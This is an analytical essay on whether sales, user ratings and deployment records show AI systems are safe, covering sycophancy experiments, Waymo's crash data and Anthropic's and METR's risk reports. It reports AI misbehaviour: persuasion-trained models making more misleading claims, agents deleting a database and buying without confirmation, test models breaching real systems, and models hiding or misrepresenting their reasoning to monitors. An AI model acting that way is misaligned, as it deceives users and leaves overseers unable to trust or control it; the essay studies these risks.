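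Small differences in how many people return can have a large effect on sales. Suppose two chatbots each gain 1,000 new users a month. If 80% of the first chatbot's users return each month and 85% of the second's do, the first will eventually have 5,000 users and the second about 6,700. If the second keeps more users because it flatters them, its larger user base is evidence of the problem, as OxyContin's sales were.

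An important weakness of the experiments is that Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral AI. In the live conversations, they instructed the comparison model to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants may therefore have preferred the sycophantic model partly because they disliked being scolded, and the scolding may also explain some of the difference in willingness to apologize. The sycophantic model was more realistic, because it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models did.

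The effect is also harder to call harmful in the live conversations. The forum's readers had judged the person in each imagined dispute to be wrong, but the researchers asked for real conflicts that were ambiguous, so some participants may have had nothing to apologize for. Each participant had only one conversation, about a fairly low-stakes conflict, and then reported what they intended to do. The experiment can't show whether they later apologized, or whether they would have tired of the flattery after a month.

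Even so, developers have reason to worry about the result, because they train their models on people's ratings of responses. If users rate flattering responses more highly, training on those ratings will teach the model to flatter, as OpenAI found in 2025 when it had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o.

### Training models to win customers

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested what happens when developers train a model directly on an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

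For each product, candidate or article, an AI model wrote two messages. Another AI model, playing 20 people, commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou then trained the first model to imitate the message that most of this simulated audience preferred. In a second version of the training, the first model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

Finally, the researchers compared each trained model with its original version on products, candidates and articles it hadn't seen. The simulated audience chose between the two models' messages, and GPT-4o checked each message against the original description or article for false and misleading claims. These results are for the version that used the comments. A model that hadn't improved would win 50% of contests.

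| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In five of the six cases, the model became both more persuasive and more misleading, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article gave at least 78. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in the campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behavior more in the social media posts.

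Success and deception don't always rise together, even within one experiment. The exception was Llama on social media, which won more contests after training while making 29% fewer false claims. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose by 40%, but the model became barely more persuasive.

In their summary, El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two numbers come from different versions of the training. In the version that produced the 6.3% gain, deceptive marketing rose by 5.7%.

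Some of the changes are also small in absolute terms. The researchers tested each model on 1,024 products. If each product accounts for one pitch, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to 27, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is very unlikely to be chance. The overall pattern is stronger evidence than most of the individual results. Across the five kinds of harm in both models, harm rose in nine of ten cases. If training had made no difference, the chance of at least nine rises would be about 1%, although the ten cases aren't fully independent because some come from the same messages.

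Training could have this effect without anyone wanting the model to lie. Suppose 2% of a model's sales pitches contain a false claim, and customers who can't check the claim prefer that pitch to an accurate one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winning pitches will then contain a false claim, so a model that learns to imitate the winners will make false claims about a fifth more often. If the developer repeats the process ten times, about 11% of the pitches will contain one.

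The simulated customers chose between pitches without owning the product, so they never discovered that a watch case wasn't silicone. Real customers would often find out, and some would return the case or leave a bad review. The simulation also left out the courts, although American law prohibits deceptive marketing. The repeat business that Klein and Leffler studied would discourage lies like the silicone claim, but it protects much less against a false death toll in a social media post, because few readers will check it.

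El and Zou also checked whether the sales training worked on real people. In 925 comparisons, human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product description 56% of the time, close to the figure for the simulated audience. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy, and didn't spend any money. Both models were also very small by current standards. A more capable model might be better at following an instruction to stay truthful, or at finding claims that nobody can check.

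None of these experiments followed a real product from training through sales to harm, so they can't show how often markets reward harmful behavior. That probably depends heavily on what customers can check. If the customers in the invented example could recognize false claims and preferred the honest pitch 60% of the time, the same ten rounds of training would reduce false claims from 2% to about 0.2%. Researchers could test this by repeating El and Zou's experiment but showing the simulated customers the original product description before they choose.

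## What the record of AI systems in use shows

Waymo's driverless taxis are probably the best evidence so far that people can learn how safe an AI system is by using it. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 90% of them in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

### Waymo's driving record

The table compares Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same areas. It counts every crash that involved a Waymo car, whoever was at fault.

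| Kind of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is hurt | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Someone is seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo also expresses this as 841 fewer crashes with injuries, which *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (Loupia, 2026) describes as a new way for the company to present its record. The 841 is the difference between about 180 crashes recorded in crash reports and the roughly 1,020 that Waymo estimates human drivers would have had over the same distance, so it depends heavily on how Waymo made that estimate.

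Waymo's researchers started with police crash records and mileage data for the counties where its cars operate. They kept only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo uses, which excluded freeways, and gave more weight to the neighborhoods where its cars drive most. Federal researchers estimate that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

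The comparison also had to count the same thing for robotaxis and other cars. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. If a robotaxi fleet crashed exactly as often as the average car, comparing its rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make it look more than 70% worse than average.

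The benchmark still doesn't adjust for the time of day. It also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it can't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. Robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer people in them to be hurt.

The independent study *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. It came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund. Robotaxi companies have to report even slight contact to the federal government, while people usually call the police only about bigger crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions of driverless crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often and were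 rear-ended 40% less often.

The results varied a lot between cities. *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (ABC7 San Francisco, 2026) gives the reduction as 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Lewinsky's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas* reports that Austin was an exception to the overall finding, though on a small sample. Waymo's own figures show the largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, at 90%. The two San Francisco numbers could both be right, since the studies cover different periods and different kinds of crash, but each gives a very different impression of how the cars perform there.

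In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale." That seems a fair summary. The study covered about 50 million Waymo miles but no freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Quartz (2026) adds that the cars in Waymo's own data drove only on urban roads mapped in advance.

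Deaths are still too rare to give a reliable rate. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and even the combined category contains only about three crashes. Atlanta had none, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate near the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, 32 times as far as Waymo's cars have driven.

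For common injuries, though, the record supports scaling to more cars in similar places. Waymo's update at 170 million miles also put the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, as did its update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026). Both figures are cumulative, so for the reduction to hold steady, the later miles must have been about as safe as the earlier ones.

Passengers couldn't have learned any of this by riding. Someone who travels 1,000 miles a year by robotaxi would expect to be in an injury crash about once in 1,500 years at Waymo's rate, and once in 265 years at the human rate. A service with either crash rate would seem perfectly safe to nearly all its customers, and the two could earn the same revenue. The evidence exists because a federal order makes companies report their crashes and because Waymo publishes its mileage. But Lewinsky reports a warning from IIHS that the present system for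 collecting crash data "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion."

Waymo describes its crash data as a check made after release, and doesn't treat that record as permission to release new software. Before each release, it decides whether the software is ready by following separate approval guidelines, backed by a safety case, which is a written argument that the remaining risk is reasonable.

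### Stopped school buses

In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast a video of a Waymo car illegally passing a stopped school bus. Federal regulators opened an investigation the next month (Wessling 2025, *Waymo recalls robotaxi software after school bus safety failures*). In November they released a letter in which the Austin school district listed 19 such violations. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

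Waymo recalled more than 3,000 robotaxis to fix a problem with illegally passing school buses. A robotaxi recall can mean a software update, and TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that every car had the new version by November 17. Texas officials had asked the company to suspend service in school districts. Waymo refused because it believed the update had solved the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). At the time, Waymo was planning to enter at least seven more cities.

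The violations came to light in Georgia and Texas, where Waymo had driven much less than in Arizona or California. New situations in these states may have contributed, but a software update may also have introduced the fault or made it worse. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers only software from the August 20 release until the November 5 release, which suggests this. If an update was responsible, the millions of miles that earlier versions had driven were no evidence about the fault, which is the National Research Council's point about modified systems.

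A car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone does not appear in the crash figures. Suppose each illegal pass has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a child. After 19 passes, there would be a 98% chance that no child had been injured. If the fleet grew until it made 1,900 such passes, there would be an 85% chance of at least one injury. Counting illegal passes could reveal the danger long before then.

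A television station and a school district gave the warning. Passengers had little reason to complain, since a car that doesn't wait for the bus gets them there sooner.

### The GPT-4o update

Bad advice from a chatbot is much harder to recognize than a crash, so developers often rely on users' ratings, which record whether people liked an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly because users had rated it well, and had to withdraw it within days.

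OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that a new version of GPT‑4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and adjusting the models to produce more of what scores well. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

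OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated tests generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who talked to the model felt that its behavior was slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI didn't require models to pass a sycophancy test before release, and the safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users.

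OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to release an update that had good numbers but made a few people uneasy. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call."

An example with invented numbers shows why the unease deserved more weight. Suppose one update in ten is badly sycophantic. Because people enjoy flattery, a sycophantic update does well in an A/B test 70% of the time and a sound one 60% of the time. A good result raises the chance that an update is sycophantic only slightly, from 10% to about 11%. Now suppose expert testers feel uneasy about half of the sycophantic updates but only a tenth of the sound ones. If they felt uneasy about an update that had done well in the A/B test, the chance that it was sycophantic would rise to 39%.

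OpenAI finished releasing the GPT-4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

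People who favor learning from deployment can fairly cite this episode as a success. Real use exposed in three days a fault that the company's own tests had missed, and OpenAI could withdraw the update quickly because it runs the model on its own computers. That is good evidence that this kind of failure can be controlled. But this sycophancy was blatant, and a milder version might have kept its good ratings for months, since the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments didn't seem to notice sycophancy.

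OpenAI said afterwards that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when A/B tests look good.

### Using tools without trusting them

Many people use AI tools that they say they don't trust. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of software developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, but more of them distrusted the accuracy of the output (46%) than trusted it (33%). In a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, published the same year, 66% used AI regularly but only 46% were willing to trust it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people, who mentioned unreliability more often than any other concern about AI.

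Rabanser and colleagues think coding assistants spread despite their mistakes because a person usually reviews the code before using it. With that review, even a tool that is often wrong can save time. Suppose a task takes 30 minutes by hand, and running the tool and checking its answer takes five. If the tool is right 70% of the time, the task takes 14 minutes on average, including the times when the developer has to redo it by hand. The tool would still save time if it were right only slightly more than one time in six.

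A sensible developer might pay for a tool that fails most of the time, and renew the subscription every year. The same tool would be useless or harmful in a job where nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably at the rest could be a good assistant but would be unacceptable as an autonomous system.

Users may also check AI output less thoroughly than this explanation requires. In the Melbourne survey, about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy. People who do this can't notice many of the tool's mistakes, so their continued use is even weaker evidence that the tool is reliable.

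The answers don't measure how accurate the tools are, though. A careful developer who checks everything might report distrusting a tool that is right 95% of the time. Stack Overflow's respondents also chose to take part, so they may not be typical. The surveys are better evidence that adoption doesn't imply trust, because so many people use these tools without believing they are accurate.

### Whether reliability rises with capability

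More capable models might make fewer mistakes of every kind. If so, the commercial success of today's models would somewhat support building larger ones, because customers pay for capability, and more capable models would also be more reliable.

This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks themselves. Rabanser and colleagues mention Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.

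To see whether newer agents are more reliable, researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did tasks from GAIA, such as searching the web and working with files, and from τ-bench, which simulates an airline's customer service. The researchers ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, changed the format of the data, and made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time. They also asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

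Accuracy alone can hide large differences in consistency. Suppose one agent always solves six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while another has a 60% chance of solving any of them. Both are 60% accurate. But for a task picked at random, the first has a 60% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and the second only 8%. The first agent's owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it. To measure this, the researchers calculate

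(2p − 1)²

for each task, where *p* is the agent's chance of success, and take the average. The first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04.

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate in customer service and barely visible on GAIA, although accuracy had risen substantially. Some components of reliability changed faster than others.

| Property | What the researchers asked | What they found in newer models |
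|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent get the same result each time? | Little improvement, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so |
| Robustness | Does it cope with faults and rewording? | Most models already handled technical faults well, with modest gains on rewording |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Stated confidence matched results better, but on GAIA agents were no better at telling their successes from their failures |
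| Safety | Does it break rules, and how badly? | Far fewer violations, most of them not severe |

The safety result supports the hopeful view because the most capable model from each company broke the fewest rules, such as the requirement to verify a customer's identity. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average.

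The consistency result is less discouraging than it looks, because Rabanser and colleagues designed the score to be independent of accuracy. An agent with a 10% chance of solving each task scores 0.64 because it fails consistently. If it improved to a 90% chance, it would still score 0.64. The score therefore measures only part of what most customers would want to know.

The study also discusses the objection that a perfect model would be perfectly reliable, making separate measurements pointless. It accepts this for a model that never fails, but argues that current models fail often enough on realistic tasks for the pattern of failures to matter. This seems right for the models tested, the newest of which were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Both now have stronger successors, and results from 26 airline tasks and 165 general ones may not hold for them. The study also didn't test deliberate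 attacks or alignment, so its encouraging safety results apply only to rule-breaking during ordinary work.

### Safety tests that measure capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) had earlier examined the same question for the benchmarks that developers use to measure safety. In *Safetywashing*, they gave dozens of language models general tests in areas such as mathematics and medical knowledge, and combined each model's results into one capability score. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

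A correlation of 100% would mean the rankings were identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models did worse on safety. These are some of the results for chat models.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognizing what is ethical in everyday situations | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 20% |
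| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could raise those scores simply by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. The improvement might still be real, since a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But it is weak evidence about the properties in the lower half of the table.

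The weapons result was almost inevitable, because that benchmark rates models as more dangerous the more they know, and more capable models know more. The sycophancy result is more informative, since nothing in the test forces a capable model to agree with its user. Both results come from models that are now far out of date, such as Llama-3 70B, and developers may have changed the pattern for sycophancy by training against it. Ren and colleagues also found that they couldn't predict by argument alone which benchmarks would correlate with capability, so someone would have to measure the relationship again for current models.

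Rabanser and colleagues' overall reliability score for agents measures predictability with the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between an agent's stated confidence and the outcome. The Brier score also rewards accuracy. If one agent is 90% confident and right 90% of the time, and another is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, both judge their own chances perfectly, but the average squared gap is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second. Across the chat models that Ren and colleagues tested, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. Some of the small gain in agents' overall reliability may therefore be a gain in accuracy, which would make the improvement in reliability itself even smaller.

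One benchmark in *Safetywashing*, Chatbot Arena, comes close to measuring commercial appeal directly. People put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The resulting ranking had a 62% correlation with capability, though researchers often treated it as a measure of alignment with human preferences. More capable models tended to win these votes, and they also tended to be more sycophantic.

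## How AI companies use experience with earlier models in risk reports

An AI developer can read what its models wrote during training, testing and use, which gives it better evidence about alignment than users' votes or sales figures. Anthropic relies on this evidence in its risk reports, where it argues that a new model is unlikely to be dangerously misaligned partly because earlier models weren't. This argument is much more careful than inferring safety from sales, and Anthropic publishes a list of the argument's weak points.

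### Claim 3.1

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models as of July 15. Its section on misalignment mainly concerns Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model that it calls Model 2. The section assesses the risk that either model might use its access to an organization's systems in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely, for example by sabotaging safety research.

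Claim 3 is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely." Misalignment is unknown if Anthropic has no particular reason to think it exists, severe if it could contribute to one of the catastrophes the company is worried about, and pervasive if it would appear across a broad range of inputs. Four narrower claims support this one.

| Claim | Evidence | How likely such misalignment is, on this evidence |
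|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Experience with earlier Anthropic models | Unlikely |
| 3.2 | Attempts to train misaligned models on purpose | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.3 | The particular training these models received | Somewhat unlikely |
| 3.4 | Tests of these models' alignment | Unlikely |

Judging by the wording, Anthropic gives its experience with earlier models about as much weight as its tests of the new ones. For Claim 3.1, it argues that the new models should behave like the old ones because it trained both in much the same way. Nobody noticed severe and pervasive misalignment in the old models, and Anthropic argues that someone would have if it had been there.

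The argument that "someone would have noticed" depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to deliberately undermine the oversight meant to catch them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic says many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

The possibility that a misaligned model is hiding can greatly weaken this evidence, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that, before considering the evidence, there is a 20% chance that a model is severely misaligned, and that the four kinds of evidence together are 64 times as likely if it isn't as if it is. The evidence then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 0.4%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model could hide well enough to make all four kinds of evidence worthless. The chance of misalignment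 then falls only to about 2.8%, seven times as high, and most of that comes from the possibility of hiding.

Anthropic lists as one limitation that "relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale." If they did, similar training would no longer imply similar behavior. The number of earlier models doesn't help much, since under the rule of succession even six well-behaved generations would give the seventh only a 7/8 chance of behaving well. A judgment of "very unlikely" therefore has to rest mostly on reasons to think the next model resembles the last.

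Mowshowitz accepts Claim 3 as Anthropic defines it, because pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up somewhere. But a model that misbehaves only when it is confident that nobody is testing it would not count as pervasively misaligned. Anthropic covers such cases under Claim 4, that the expected harm from "context-dependent" misalignment is low, but is less confident in this claim than in Claim 3. Mowshowitz thinks this kind of misalignment could be just as dangerous as the pervasive kind.

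Together, the claims would have implied a "very low" risk, but Anthropic rated it "low" because of its uncertainty. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), this rating was higher than in the previous report, and the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

### Unreliability as a safety argument

Anthropic had tried this kind of argument a year earlier. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, describe that report as practice for when the company's policy would require one. It dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic (2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage was "very low, but not completely negligible."

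Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage risk report relied on Opus 4's limited capabilities, its lack of consistent dangerous goals, its similarity to earlier models, and monitoring. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the "observed behavior of deployed models" as one kind of evidence behind the report. Anthropic left out most of what it had learned from releasing Opus 4 because it wanted the argument to apply to later models too.

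The first of the pilot's three main claims was that Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks. It often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, and it sometimes got simple arithmetic wrong. A model like that would probably make noticeable mistakes carrying out an elaborate plan. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task along with a harmful one that it had to keep secret. When it reasoned at length before acting, it couldn't avoid mentioning the secret task.

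In 2025, part of the case that the model was safe was that it wasn't very reliable. Customers pay for models that finish longer tasks with fewer mistakes, and every such improvement weakens this argument. The eight main claims in the August 2026 report do not include unreliability.

METR agreed with the pilot's conclusion but thought that Opus 4 might be able to keep simple thoughts, such as noticing that it was in a test, out of its written reasoning. Training that penalizes what a model writes in its reasoning can teach it to do this. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on Opus 4. When METR asked for details, the company looked again and found that it might not have been negligible. METR still considered hidden misalignment unlikely, because of experience with previous models and Opus 4's limited capabilities.

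In February, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put experience with earlier models first among its reasons for expecting a model to be safe. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) said that METR would have been less confident about Claude Opus 4.6 if the public had not already been using the commercial release for weeks without a major incident.

A month later, Anthropic (2026) again cited its experience with earlier models when it assessed Mythos Preview. But Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as giving "less overall weight to this continuity argument than we have previously", because Mythos Preview was so much more capable than those models. Anthropic was right to do this, and the same reasoning implies that the argument is weakest after a big jump in capability, when people most need to know whether the new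 model is safe.

### Limited capability as a rival explanation

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes gave METR's view of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and much less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

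METR's review was fairly lightweight, and it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It matters a great deal whether a model behaves well because it is aligned or because it is weak. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being misaligned and, if it is, a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year, because it isn't capable enough. The overall risk for the year is 0.03%. If the year passes without a catastrophe, the chance that the model is misaligned is still almost exactly 30%, because that outcome was certain if the model was aligned and 99.9% likely if it wasn't, a likelihood ratio of 1.001.

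The developer now trains a stronger model in the same way, and it inherits whatever alignment the first one had. If this model is misaligned, it has a one-in-five chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The overall risk is now 6%, 200 times as high as it was with the first model. The first model's clean year was accurate evidence that it was safe to use, but almost no evidence about whether it was safe because it was aligned or because it was less capable.

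Anthropic answers this well by looking for failed attempts as well as catastrophes. A weak model that wanted to sabotage something should try it clumsily and get caught. If so, a clean record is evidence of alignment, and the weaker the model, the better the evidence. The strength of this evidence also depends on how many misaligned models would try anything. In the table below, a misaligned model that tries something gets caught 90% of the time, one that doesn't try never gets caught, and an aligned model always has a clean record.

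| Share of misaligned models that would try something | Likelihood ratio of a clean record | A 70% chance of alignment becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10 | 96% |
| Half | 1.8 | 81% |
| One in ten | 1.1 | 72% |
| None | 1 | 70% |

A misaligned model might not misbehave because it never gets a suitable opportunity, or because it is waiting until it is strong enough to succeed, which writers on AI risk call a treacherous turn. Waiting takes planning and self-control, and Opus 4 couldn't even keep a task secret. The top half of the table therefore seems a reasonable guide to models of that generation, but the bottom half becomes more plausible as models become more capable.

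There are signs that AI models are becoming harder to monitor. Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5.1, is among the most capable it has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and at completing covert side tasks without detection. The company treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. Older models' records are therefore easier to interpret than those of newer models, but older models are also less similar to whatever the company builds next.

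Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that he considered most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about alignment in the future.

### What went wrong in testing in 2026

In July 2026, several OpenAI research models breached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

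Anthropic then found similar problems with its own models. On July 30, it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. On August 4, the AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

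Customers could not have discovered these failures, because they happened in tests, and Anthropic's models were running without the cybersecurity safeguards that it builds into released versions. Those safeguards may well make the released versions much safer. But because customers use the model and its safeguards together, a clean record among them is little evidence of what the model would do without the safeguards.

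Anthropic's own records were also incomplete. It found the first three incidents by having an AI search about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. That search missed a set of transcripts, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, that involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic didn't find it until August.

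When METR was reassured in March by Opus 4.6's weeks of trouble-free public use, the January incident had been logged but not noticed. The public record METR relied on may still have been accurate, since the incident involved an early version of the model in a test. But Claim 3.1 depends on Anthropic noticing when its models misbehave, and it took about seven months to notice this incident. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection about the first three incidents, which Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. In its 2025 review, METR had already advised Anthropic to put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents, so that "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing.

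Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That is one incident per 120 million transcripts, compared with one in 47,000 among the 141,000 transcripts where Claude might have had internet access. Most of the 481 million could not have produced this kind of failure, so including them makes the rate look about 2,500 times lower.

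People disagree about how strongly the incidents suggest misalignment. In Anthropic's four cases, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected it to the real internet. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic told Congress this mistake was the best explanation and later retreated from that position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

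The setup mistake explains why the models could reach real systems, but it doesn't fully explain what they did there. It doesn't explain the AI Security Institute's case, because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, such as Mythos 5 continuing to believe it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it wasn't. The other was a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

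None of this refutes Claim 3. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in, thought that OpenAI's models had been trying to get a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme. Anthropic had described milder cases of both of its alignment problems in its published assessments of earlier models. Anyone who read those cases as near misses could have predicted the trouble, but experience with the earlier models didn't reveal how much harm the same behavior could do in a more capable model.

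### Models that customers have not used

Customers only have experience with models that a company has released, and its most capable models are often unreleased. Customers had no experience with Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release. Mowshowitz notes that it was only 1.5 points ahead on a general index of capability, or about a month's progress. But on a measure of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers in building other models, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5.

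METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

Anthropic also argues in its August report that catastrophic harm is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from internal use. If that is right, even a perfect safety record with customers would be evidence about only the smaller part of the risk.

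By November, the gap between public and unreleased models seems to have grown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. They also said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for human monitors. Some employees thought these problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

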